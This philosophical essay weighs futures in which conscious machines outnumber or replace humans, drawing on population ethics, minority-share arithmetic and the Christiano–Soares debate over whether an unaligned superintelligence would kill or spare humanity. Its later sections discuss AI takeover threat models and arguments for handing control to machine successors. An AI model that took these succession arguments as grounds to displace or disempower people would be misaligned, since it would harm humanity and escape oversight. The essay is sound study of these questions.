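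Which of them is right may depend on the project. A mathematician might be happy for a machine to finish her proof. A cancer researcher might be less happy to be succeeded by machines, since they can't get cancer and wouldn't need a cure, and a grandmother who hoped to pass on her recipes would have nobody left to eat the food. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who speak about AI risk, includes the hope that AI-led space missions could carry human knowledge and DNA as a time capsule. A capsule would preserve a record of human life, but Scheffler argues that we want people to go on living it. He thinks there is something conservative about valuing, because valuing singing or friendship partly means wanting it to continue.

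Each side also offers a psychological explanation for the other's view. Shiller puts resistance down to the understandable bias of "creatures attached to their own existence". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces the appeal of succession to the discomfort of thinking about AI risk, which is easier to bear if people see the end of humanity as heroic or inevitable. Either explanation could be correct without showing who is right, because a belief can be true or justified even if people hold it for comfort or out of self-interest.

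If Williams, Frick or Scheffler is right, D contains a real loss, but it could still be a better world overall than one in which humans survive. The claim that the loss outweighs everything the machines gain needs a further judgement. Small surviving human communities would avoid much of the loss and take little from the machines, so the case for complete extinction is weak even for someone who accepts most of what Shiller says.

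### D, E and F

E is the easiest of the three to judge. On any view that a future has value only if someone enjoys or cares about it, E has no value after the last human dies. On a person-affecting view, this wouldn't be a further loss if people had freely chosen to have no children, but the view still gives no reason to prefer E.

D is a moral catastrophe if the machines killed people to bring it about, regardless of how good the resulting world is. If humans died out willingly and the machines live well, someone judging impartially could welcome the outcome, someone with a person-affecting view would be neutral, and Williams could still refuse to take the machines' side. People today can choose a sensible policy without settling this dispute, because extinction is irreversible and nobody yet knows how to tell D from E.

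Some supporters of F would be horrified by D. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label "AI successionism" hides them. Successionists would let separate machines take over, while many others in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and thinks they mainly disagree about who should replace us. Torres places Altman in the second group. In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

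Musk used the same phrase on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this to mean that machines should replace us. Musk didn't say in the post that humans must disappear, and he had called himself "very pro-human" in February. But their reading is easy to understand, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the computer is running.

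Some people hope that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because the posthumans would have no use for people who took up space and resources. Humans would be in serious danger if posthumans valued only efficiency. But coexistence is still possible, since Earth is a small part of what a spacefaring civilisation could use, and people today protect many animals that do nothing for them. Torres's argument shows that coexistence would depend on the posthumans' goodwill, unless humans kept some power of their own.

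In The Nation, Torres also expects the rich to reserve uploading for themselves. Everyone in F has chosen to upload, but in a real transition some people might not get the chance. If the wealthy uploaded first and then priced everyone else out of food and land, only uploads would remain, as in a small version of F, but the transition would be as coercive as the worst versions of D.

If uploads are conscious and are the same people as before, F loses much less than D. Friendships, memories and unfinished work would all continue, and Scheffler's cancer researcher would at least have helped to keep her friends alive until they could upload. The human body and whatever depends on it would disappear. If uploads are conscious but only copies, the originals have died but left contented successors. If uploads feel nothing, F ends the same way as E, after a sadder history. The first volunteers couldn't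 settle for everyone else whether uploads are conscious, because an upload that felt nothing would still report that the procedure had gone well.

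## Whether the proportion matters in itself

In A, ten billion people live well and still make the decisions. They have lost only their status as the sole minds capable of science, art or moral argument. If A is still worse than the same world without machines, the reason must be the smaller human share of intelligence. On the total and average views, a small human share is not bad in itself, but both views imply that humanity's later extinction would matter little compared with the machines' welfare. Theories that give weight to being important, rare or different come closer to explaining why anyone would mind being outnumbered.

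### A million machines for every human

Suppose ten billion humans with a welfare of 80 each live alongside ten million billion (10¹⁶) conscious machines with a welfare of 60 each. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. The scores are invented, and nobody knows how to compare a machine's happiness with a person's, but the example illustrates how the theories differ.

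The humans have 8 × 10¹¹ units of welfare in total, and the machines have 6 × 10¹⁷. On the total view, adding the machines makes the world about 750,000 times better, and humans then have about 1/750,000 of all welfare. On the average view, adding the machines makes the world much worse, because average welfare falls from 80 to 60.00002, even though no human is worse off than before.

If h is the human share of all minds, average welfare is

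80h + 60(1 − h) = 60 + 20h.

The average therefore depends on the proportion of machines only because the machines are less happy than the humans. If the machines were at 80, the average would stay the same however many there were, and if they were at 90, it would rise. Ten million billion extra humans at 60 would lower it exactly as much as the machines do.

The table shows what happens as the number of machines grows. Its last column gives the average difference in welfare between two minds picked at random. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) uses this measure of inequality to illustrate egalitarian theories.

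| Conscious machines | Human share of minds | Human share of welfare | Average welfare | Fall in average if humans disappear | Average gap between two minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 80 | undefined | 0 |
| 10 billion | 50% | 57% | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 1.3% | 60.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 million billion | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 60.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |

Nearly all the fall in average welfare happens before the human share reaches 1%. Inequality is greatest when humans and machines are equally numerous, and it almost vanishes when machines outnumber humans a million to one, because nearly every pair of minds is then a pair of machines. Someone who cares about average welfare or equality therefore has little reason to be more alarmed by a human share of one in a million than by one in a hundred.

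If the humans die out peacefully and the machines carry on as before, average welfare drops by only 0.00002. Total welfare drops by 8 × 10¹¹ units, as much as it would if the machines had never existed, and this absolute loss is what matters to Greaves. But on impartial views, a gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If humanity's disappearance freed enough land and energy to raise each machine's welfare by 0.0001, the machines would gain 10¹² units, and the world would be better on the total view. On the average view, a gain of just over 0.00002 each would be enough.

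A shrinking human share of intelligence is not extinction, but it means that a later human extinction would matter little on impartial views. Williams and Frick would still reject replacing humans with other intelligences, even if no one were killed.

### When adding humans helps

The average view has a further consequence for humans who live among machines. Start with N machines whose average welfare is c, and add n humans whose average welfare is w. The new average is

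(Nc + nw) / (N + n) = c + n(w − c) / (N + n).

The last term is positive only if w is greater than c, so adding humans improves the world only if their welfare exceeds the average of the minds already there. If the machines' welfare is 60, adding humans at 80 improves the world slightly. On the average view, adding humans at 55 would make the world worse, even though they would have good lives and harm nobody.

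When N is far larger than n, dividing by N + n is almost the same as dividing by N, whatever n is. The ranking of different human populations then depends on n(w − c), the total amount by which human welfare exceeds c. Philosophers call a theory that adds up such amounts a critical-level view. It is additive, meaning that each life's contribution to the total doesn't depend on who else exists.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view converges on a critical-level view in this way given a large enough "background population", meaning the minds whose number and welfare stay the same whatever anyone chooses. They prove the same for variable value theories, which *Population Ethics* describes as close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones.

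For example, a government might have to choose between 10 billion humans with welfare of 90 each and 20 billion with welfare of 80 each. Without machines, the average view favors the smaller population. If there are also a huge number of machines with welfare of 60 each, it favors the larger one, because 20 billion humans at 20 above the machines' level add 400 billion units to the total, while 10 billion at 30 above add only 300 billion. The two options tie when there are 20 billion machines, where both give an average of 70, and the larger population is better when there are more machines than that.

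This is consistent with the finding that human extinction would count for little, because the two results concern different choices. If a choice affects only humans, the machines are background, and the number of humans at stake matters a great deal. Tarsney and Thomas describe a case in which ten billion present people, each with a welfare of 1, could make sacrifices to protect 10¹⁷ future people, each with a welfare of 2. With no background population, the average view would justify a sacrifice of about two billionths of a unit each to cut the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion. With a background of 10²⁰ minds at an average welfare of zero, it would justify about 0.02 units each, or 2% of each present person's welfare, for the same reduction. Human survival counts for little only when a choice also affects the machines, so that their interests compete with it.

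The background population may already be huge. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion are alive at any time and a tenth of them die each year. They think it plausible that the average welfare of such animals is close to zero, though they call such claims speculative. If it is exactly zero, and these mammals count equally with humans and machines, adding the machines raises the average from about 0.000001 to about 0.9 instead of lowering it from 80 to 60. So even on the average view, the case against adding the machines depends on leaving past animals out of the average.

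One could deliberately ignore it by applying the average view only to minds one's choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this can put two people in conflict even if they hold the same theory and know the same facts. In their example, the first person creates someone with a life slightly worse than nothing to change which later population the second person will choose. Both would have preferred another combination of choices, but following their shared theory prevents it.

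The average view also has the ugly implication that, in a world of contented machines, creating one life of agony can be better than creating ten good lives. If the large background population averages 60, one new life at −100 contributes −160, while ten new lives at 40 contribute −200 in total. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Strong Sadistic Addition. It is a strong reason not to base an objection to being outnumbered on the average view.

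### Importance and rarity

People may dislike the thought of a tiny human share because they feel humanity would no longer matter much, not because of any effect on welfare. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, explains this feeling by separating a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention it deserves given everything else of value. A toothache is just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one, but it can be less significant in the infinite one.

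Kahane denies that the size of the universe makes humans insignificant, because nearly all of it seems to contain nothing worth caring about. If Earth has the only sentient life, humans may be the most important things in the cosmos. If there are many other intelligent beings, he thinks our significance would be "massively diluted" and our continued existence would matter little. He was writing about aliens, but conscious machines would have the same effect.

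*Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, a later paper by Kahane, gives a more exact account, in which a thing's importance depends on how much difference it makes to the overall value of some domain, compared with the other things in it. Ben Jonson would have been more important to Elizabethan literature if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's own plays and influence had been the same. If only their own welfare counted, the humans in the example would account for one part in 750,000 of the difference.

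But people also make a difference through what they cause. In A, humans decide how the machines live, so much of the machines' welfare depends on human choices, whereas in B it doesn't. The human share is the same in both, yet people in A may be the most important beings who have ever lived, while those in B have become unimportant. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit's thought that whether the universe's existence will have been worthwhile may depend on us and our successors. Anyone who values that responsibility would suffer a real loss if humans stopped being the beings on whom most depends, but it would mainly be a loss of power.

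The philosophers David Benatar and Nick Hughes hold that nothing can be cosmically important unless it has a large causal effect on a cosmic scale. Kahane disagrees. He thinks the only valuable thing in the universe would matter even if it never left its planet. If Benatar and Hughes are right, humans have no cosmic importance to lose, and they might gain some in A if the machines they direct spread through space.

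It is doubtful that a smaller share of importance is bad for anyone. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion, so each person's share of humanity has fallen by almost nine tenths, yet few people feel they have lost anything as a result. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow, a guest on Hotel Bar Sessions' *What if our cosmic unimportance is itself not all that important?*, argues that people would be freer and more fulfilled if they gave up the quest for cosmic importance. Kahane is more sympathetic to the wish for importance, because most people only want to avoid being insignificant, not to be supremely important.

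Numbers could also affect the value of humans more directly, through rarity. Kahane points out that the remains of an ancient statue are more valuable if few others like it exist, and he thinks intelligence is likewise more valuable if it is rare in the universe. If so, conscious machines would reduce the value humans have from being rare, even if the machines did nothing to them.

The effect of dilution depends on whether the extra value that comes from rarity belongs to human life in particular or to intelligence in general. If it belongs to human life, dilution doesn't reduce it and only extinction destroys it. Ten million billion machines wouldn't make human beings any more common, just as a medieval church doesn't become less rare when developers surround it with office blocks. If it belongs to intelligence, dilution removes most of it and also makes humans easier to replace. Kahane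 leans towards the second view, since he thinks it matters greatly that beings like us exist, but not especially that they are human.

### Copies and variety

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Tarsney, gives a reason to care what kinds of minds there are as well as how many. It compares a world of extremely varied people, all with excellent lives, with one of the same number of identical copies of the best-off person. MacAskill finds the varied world better and expects others to agree, but standard theories imply that the world of copies is better.

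His argument takes two steps. First, raising everyone in the varied world to the welfare of its best-off person improves that world. Second, the improved world has exactly the same welfare scores as the world of copies, so the two are equally good on any theory that depends only on welfare scores. On such theories, the world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. If a future civilisation could easily copy digital minds, these theories imply that the best use of its resources would be to find the most efficient happy mind and copy it endlessly.

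The Saturation View avoids this by giving each additional similar experience less value and capping their combined value. This could greatly change the human share of value. Suppose, counting lives rather than experiences for simplicity, that the 10¹⁶ machines are copies of only a thousand designs, and that the copies of one design can never count for more than a million different lives. All the machines together then count as a billion lives at 60 units each, worth 6 × 10¹⁰ units. If the humans differ enough to count in full, they supply 93% of the world's value instead of one part in 750,000.

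If machines were far more varied than humans, as Shiller thinks they could be, the ten billion humans might instead be the near-duplicates, and their share of value would be even smaller than their share of welfare.

Either way, variety is no reason to oppose dilution as such, because adding new kinds of happy mind is an improvement whatever it does to the human share. Human lives would add less only if the machines' experiences closely resembled ours. Variety is a reason to avoid extinction, since some kinds of experience might disappear with the last human. But a few thousand people from many cultures might preserve much of that variety, so it is a stronger reason to prefer C to D than to prefer B to C.

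Whether variety has value in itself is also disputed. *The Reified Referent*, a critical reply, allows that variety may be useful, for instance because it helps exploration, but warns that prizing it for its own sake could widen the range of good and bad feeling while reducing stability and tranquillity. Forethought's draft also treats suffering the same way as happiness, so the billionth copy of the same torment would make the world almost no worse. MacAskill admits that the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept.

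### Being outnumbered already

Humans are already a negligible part of life on Earth by weight. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is a census of all living matter. Humans make up about 0.01% of it according to Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life*, or one part in nine thousand according to Caltech Magazine's *Earth in the Balance*. Yet they have transformed the rest. Mongabay's *Biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018) reports that the biomass of wild land mammals has fallen by 85% since a wave of extinctions among large animals began about 50,000 years ago, and that whaling and other hunting have cut marine mammal biomass by about 80%.

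Humanity's share of biomass can therefore be tiny without any loss of power, and nobody is worse off when a growing forest reduces it further. This is only weak reassurance about machines, because trees don't compete with people to make decisions and few people ever took pride in humanity's weight. Kahane quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus. But people admire Newton for his physics, so a machine that was better at physics would challenge his standing more than a larger animal does.

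Peoples who have become minorities in their own homelands are a closer comparison. In 1840 New Zealand had about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans. Māori now number almost 900,000 but are only about 18% of the population. They haven't died out, but they have suffered severe losses. The colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land in the 1860s, and its land courts made it easier for settlers to buy much of the rest. Many schools punished children for speaking Māori. Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867, although their numbers would have justified about fifteen.

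Two other colonies help to show that most of these losses came from lost power rather than from the proportion itself. Indigenous Fijians were less than half of Fiji's population for much of the twentieth century, but they kept more than 80% of the land because the law prevented its sale. Indians lost control of their government even though they were over 99% of the population of British India.

Some losses come from proportion. Even without any injustice, a person who belongs to a small minority can rarely use their own language with a stranger, and most shops, films and public holidays are designed for somebody else. In a democracy, a larger share can also bring power, because a majority can outvote a minority on everything. Machines that could vote and copy themselves would soon be the majority.

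| Loss | Main cause | Would people in A suffer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Land and resources | Lost power | No, while humans make and enforce the law |
| Schools that suppress a language | Lost power | No |
| Defeat in every vote | Proportion, under majority rule | Only if the machines can vote |
| A public culture made for others | Proportion where people live | Possibly |
| Too few people to keep a culture going | Small numbers | No, with ten billion people |

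Proportion matters mainly in the places where people spend their lives. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 native speakers, about 0.005% of humanity, but it thrives because they are the majority in Iceland and run its schools and broadcasters. A million machines per human might change daily life very little if they were in distant data centres or in orbit, but they would matter much more if they wrote most of the books, held most of the conversations and took part in every meeting. People in A could set aside towns, schools or publications for humans only, but people in B would need the machines' permission to do so.

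If the machines are conscious, the proportion also makes human power over them harder to justify. Fijians' control of their land came partly at the expense of Indo-Fijians, many of whom farmed it on leases they could lose. In 1987, soldiers overthrew an elected government that had strong Indo-Fijian support. In A, ten billion humans would rule a million times as many minds, which might have no say. On an impartial view, this rule may be a more serious objection to A than humans being outnumbered.

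## How to value a future in which human values survive in a minority

The world can still be run according to human values when humans are a minority. This would be true in A if the machines did everything as people would want it done, although people do only a millionth of the thinking. Conversely, ten billion people could own half the galaxy but, after centuries of machine persuasion, want nothing that anyone alive today would call good. To judge such futures, we need the minority share, which is the fraction of all resources used in accordance with human values, rather than the human share of intelligence.

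"Human values" is a simplification, because people disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people agree as much as they do partly because health, wealth and freedom help with almost any aim. Once technology makes these abundant, people can pursue much more specific goals, and a life designed for the greatest pleasure may look less and less like one designed to satisfy the most desires. Even two people who both want to maximize happiness could disagree about which experiences are best. The minority share therefore depends on whose values one uses to measure it. The arithmetic below assumes a single set of values.

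### The minority-share formula

Let s be the minority share, and let m be the value that the majority produces with each unit of resources, judged by human values. If using all resources exactly as human values would have them used is worth 1, the value of the future is

V = s + (1 − s)m.

The table gives V for a minority share of one in a million.

| m | V | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing is lost |
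| 0.1 | 0.1000009 | About a tenth of the possible value is realised |
| 0 | 0.000001 | Almost everything is lost |
| −0.01 | −0.009999 | The future is worse than an empty universe |

With a share this small, V is almost equal to m. When m is 0.1, doubling the minority share to two in a million adds less than a millionth to the value of the future, while raising m to 0.2 adds a tenth. Anyone who accepts the formula should therefore care far more about what the machines do with their resources than about whether humans keep one millionth or two. Very little harm would also cancel the good the minority does, since V falls to zero when m is about minus one millionth.

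The formula, like the total view, treats value as linear, so twice as many well-used resources are worth twice as much. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome?* calls such views unbounded because they set no upper limit on how good a future could be.

### When a little is nearly enough

Many of the things people want aren't linear. Somebody who hopes to see her grandchildren grow up in a peaceful country doesn't want a billion times as much of it. Saturating values like hers can be represented by

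s / (s + k),

where k is the share of resources that would satisfy them halfway. Suppose that k is one billionth. A minority share of one in a million then gives 0.000001 / 0.000001001, or about 0.999.

| Minority share | Linear value, with m = 0 | Saturating value |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 1 | almost 1 |
| one thousandth | 0.001 | 0.999999 |
| one millionth | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| one billionth | 0.000000001 | 0.5 |
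| one trillionth | 0.000000000001 | 0.001 |

A millionth of the sun's output is roughly twenty million times the power that humanity uses today, and ten billion people could live extraordinarily well on it. To someone with saturating values, falling from everything to a millionth would be a trivial loss, while falling from a millionth to a trillionth would be a disaster. Someone with linear values would hold almost the reverse view, because the first fall would already have removed nearly all the value.

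The two people disagree about how much is missing from the other 999,999 parts, even if they agree on every fact about this future, including how many people live in it and how happy they are. Many people hold both kinds of value. They might be content with one good planet for humanity but still think the billionth case of torture matters no less than the first.

Saturating values can be harder to satisfy than the table suggests, partly because of harm. Forethought distinguishes between adding up goods and bads together and doing so separately. Suppose that a future contains 1,000 units of good and 10 of bad, and that 10 units of either take someone halfway to the limit. If she subtracts the bad first, 990 units remain, and the future scores 990 / (990 + 10), or 0.99. If she applies the limit to each separately, the goods score 0.99 and the bads 0.5, for a result of 0.49. If the future were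 a thousand times larger, with the same proportion of bad, its score would rise to 0.99999 by the first method. By the second, it would drop to about 0.001, because the good was already near its limit and the bad would now be near its limit too.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* finds that most plausible moral views, whether or not they set an upper limit on value, are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. The figure of 0.999 therefore reflects the view of someone who is satisfied by a safe and prosperous human community and doesn't mind much what happens elsewhere.

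### Choosing when unsure

Someone unsure which kind of value is right still has to act. For example, a government might have to choose between a guarantee that one millionth of all resources will serve human values and a gamble with a 10% chance that all of them will and a 90% chance that none will. This example assumes that m is zero.

| Policy | Linear value | Saturating value |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
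| Gamble | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guarantee a millionth and gamble for the rest | 0.1000009 | 0.9991 |

If we weight each column by how likely we think that kind of value is to be right, the guarantee beats the gamble unless we are at least 90% confident in linear values. But this depends on giving the best outcome a score of 1 in both columns, and philosophers have no agreed way to set that scale. Someone with linear values might say that a universe full of happy lives is worth a billion times as much as one contented planet, and multiply the linear column by a billion. The gamble would then win even if linear values had only a one in a million chance of being right.

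The third policy avoids the problem because it is the best of the three on both views, however anyone compares the views. Setting aside a millionth of resources loses almost no value on the linear view and secures nearly all the possible value on the saturating view. Forethought similarly concludes that society should aim to give a small fraction of resources to views that need only a little to be satisfied. In practice, getting the guarantee might require a sacrifice, for instance if a rival would grant it only to people who gave up the gamble.

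Shulman and Bostrom apply the same idea to dividing resources between humans and digital minds. In the paper that discusses machine voting, they suggest some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more welfare than a human from the same resources, perhaps because they run faster or feel more intense pleasure. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the last division is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think this division may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything from an ordinary human standpoint, because digital minds would make the total so large. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, 0.01% of the new total would be a hundred times all of today's wealth.

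Shulman and Bostrom would therefore accept a lower chance of either extreme in return for a higher chance of the compromise. They would also add measures against creating extreme misery, since people with very different values can agree to prevent it. The proposal is attractive to someone who worries mainly about how well humans will live, but much less so to someone who minds losing control.

### What the majority's share is worth

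For anyone with linear values, nearly everything depends on m. In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what its makers want, would still be morally valuable. He distinguished between whether an AI is conscious or deserves sympathy and whether it wants good things. An AI that controls the future will mostly fill it with what it wants, so its aims should affect m far more than its own experiences do. Christiano doubted that value would appear by luck. Even if an AI wanted many copies of some object and those objects happened to be conscious, he would expect little valuable experience, because nobody would be trying to make that experience good.

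He also rejected the intuition that we should be happy with whatever our AI descendants choose. People who feel this way tend to think of AI as a child, but he thought comparing AI to a company was just as reasonable. An automated company might spread through the universe pursuing some strange version of profit as easily as an automated child might spread its own kind of art.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes this pessimism. It suggests that people assign such futures very little value because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or at least a mind with alien or random preferences. Its evidence for the influence of this stereotype includes a Twitter poll, which is weak support, but the objection has some force. Today's models learn from human writing, so there is no reason to treat their preferences as random. Those preferences could still be far from good enough, since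 on a fussy view even many futures that humans would plan have low value.

Machine futures should also be compared with what humans would achieve, which may be well short of a perfect future, valued at 1. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. While working on the essays, he raised this to between 5% and 10%. Suppose that humans in control would achieve 0.1 and machines would achieve 0.05. Handing control to machines would then lose half the value humans could expect, not the 95% that a comparison with a perfect future suggests.

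The machines wouldn't have to be cruel for m to be negative. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and machines indifferent to suffering might build workers that could feel pain if such workers did their jobs better. Disagreements about values can matter just as much. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI might seem empty even after much moral reflection, with the "Worthy Successor" idea that Faggella promotes. The first implies that m is near zero for the machines in D. On the second, m could be above 1, because humans might never have made as much of the future as the machines would.

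Christiano described one unaligned AI that he thought might deserve the future. Its makers would simulate a planet like Earth, wait for evolution to produce a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then show its inhabitants the real world and hand it over to them. He called this an implausible engineering plan, but it shows that a good successor need not be designed to obey us. He reasoned partly from a version of the golden rule. If some civilisations were willing to hand over control to others that would have done the same in their position, each would have a chance of surviving its own failures. It might be extremely hard to work out which civilisations would do the same, because that would mean predicting how alien societies would act in situations that nobody had simulated.

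Christiano thought in 2018 that which AIs would make good successors was perhaps the highest-impact question in moral philosophy, because it couldn't be put off. That urgency is also a reason not to rely on an answer, which would have to be reached quickly. An AI that does what people want leaves them free to hand over power later, whereas they may be unable to take power back from a bad successor.

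### Whether the machines would leave humans anything

All of this assumes that the minority gets any share. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence with no concern for humans would leave them nothing. Even if it had the whole sun to use, it could also take the energy in the Earth's living things. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze even if the machine never touched the planet. It would also have a reason to remove people who had built one superintelligence and might build a competitor.

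Christiano replied below the post that Soares should have considered how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by a month, which is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years. An AI would therefore need only a tiny preference for human survival to leave people alone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they don't believe in.

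In a later exchange between the two, Christiano argued that humans, the one example we have of highly intelligent minds, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures' preferences. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI would have less than a millionth of that kindness, particularly since developers train it to imitate kind people and behave kindly.

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share our values completely, because there are many ways to care about "humans". An AI might grant people's every wish and let them ruin themselves, or replace them with improved imitations. He also isn't sure that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says that if there were a cheap way to satisfy every fish, he would rather spend the money helping fish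 grow into creatures that understand friendship.

Christiano's estimate of how few resources it would take to keep humans alive seems more convincing than his estimate of how kind AIs would be. If survival takes so few resources, indifference alone is a weak reason to expect everyone to die, but a small dislike of humans, or a slight preference for some other use of the Earth, would outweigh a small kindness. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. He considered indifference a less likely cause than war between AI systems, in which a few days' advantage could decide who won, or a takeover by weak AIs that had no safer way to stop people from resisting.

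This dispute matters a great deal to a person with saturating values and hardly at all to a person with linear values. By the formula above, a person with saturating values would put the worth of a kindness of one billionth at 0.5, and of no kindness at zero. Soares said he had given the details little thought because he was mainly concerned with what happens to the rest of the universe. Another participant answered that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the cosmos, so a prediction of near-certain death shouldn't be used in place of a prediction that humanity won't control the cosmos. Soares suspected that people would change their minds about this if they reflected.

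### Whether a minority can last

A share that exists today may be gone in a million years. In the earlier example about wealth, humans lost ground because they consumed part of what they owned. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) generalises this to any agents that spend resources on what they value while their competitors spend only on growth.

Bostrom questions the comforting idea that evolution tends upwards, from bacteria to humans and on to something better. Any creatures able to study their past will find that it led to creatures like them, so our successful history is poor evidence of a reliable trend. Evolution could also keep producing more complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything we care about. He describes two ways this could happen.

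The first scenario is an early version of how D could turn into E, with separate programs replacing whole minds. In this scenario, the uploads themselves outsource their work, perhaps starting with the arithmetic in their accounts and ending with the management of their own affairs. Some would prefer to keep doing these things, as a gardener may prefer to grow her own vegetables, but they would be less efficient.

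In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, dancing, art, love and play may have lasted in humans because they once helped people to survive or find partners. Some could have been costly signals, like a peacock's tail, which are convincing because an unhealthy or untalented individual can't produce them. Digital minds might have no use for such displays, since an auditor could inspect their code and certify their abilities. Endless drab labour might then be the most successful way of life, and minds that spent time on dancing or play would become rarer with each generation.

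Bostrom calls agents that spend resources on things like these "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. A small disadvantage would squeeze them out. Suppose they start with a share of one in a million and increase by 1% less than their competitors in each generation. After a thousand generations, their share is about four in a hundred billion, and the saturating value has fallen from 0.999 to 0.04.

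That calculation assumes the total stays fixed. Bostrom notes that agents can be outcompeted either by falling in number or by having their share of the total shrink towards nothing even while their numbers grow. Only someone with linear values has to regret the smaller share in the second case, because a community that becomes richer and safer may have everything that saturating values require.

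One remedy would be to stop purely competitive agents from ever arising, but a single lapse anywhere could defeat this, because those agents would multiply. Another would be to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing agents that only grow and subsidising those that flourish. A country that did this alone would have slower economic growth than its neighbours and would eventually lose to them. Bostrom concludes that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a "singleton", a single decision-making power able to solve every major global coordination problem. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a set of self-enforcing shared rules.

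A singleton would have to control its territory for as long as the competitive danger lasted. If it had bad aims, nobody would be left to correct it, so creating one could itself be an existential catastrophe. It therefore matters whether the competitive danger is as serious as Bostrom feared.

Carl Shulman, who later wrote the paper on digital minds with him, argued in 2012 that it is much less serious in space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. The Eudaimonians need not lose, because they can copy the Locusts' strategy, expand at almost full speed, and start creating happy lives only when nothing is left to claim.

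The Eudaimonians' values would barely slow their travel. A probe that builds copies of itself at each star already has to carry an AI, maps and a large library of technical knowledge. An instruction to create good lives later might enlarge this store by one part in a billion. Shulman suggested that it might slow the probe's journey by only a trillionth, because the rest of the probe would be much heavier than the store. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, less than the random delays caused by meteorites or the uneven spacing of stars.

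Because the universe is expanding, probes can only ever reach galaxies within a few billion light years, and the race ends before an advantage of a trillionth matters. If there were endless resources in every direction, even that advantage would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. Shulman added that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so probes needn't mutate as animals do.

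Robin Hanson commented that this would work for a civilisation that held a large part of the original frontier and was patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else until the race had passed it by. He thought this would take much foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

Shulman's argument is a good reply to Bostrom for values that can wait, such as a wish to fill distant galaxies with happy people. It helps much less with needs such as food, homes and free time, which people can't put off until the end of a race that lasts billions of years. The argument also implies that a civilisation keeps the share it starts with but doesn't enlarge it. Two equal civilisations would each end with about half the universe, but a minority that launches one probe in a million would end with about a millionth,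 provided that others can't seize what it has claimed.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a report from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi asks how likely it is that competition will decide the outcome. The report defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might still turn out well, because the definition doesn't depend on how good it is. The historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore tended to defeat hunter-gatherers in fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Over thousands of years, farming spread to nearly everyone without anyone having chosen this for humanity.

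Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- a world government that bans harmful but advantageous practices;
- strong coordination among independent states or other powers;
- a strong advantage for defenders, so that a community can ignore its competitors and still survive.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a world government, a 50% chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The lower bound is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. If the three conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 78% for the lower bound to fall below 1%.

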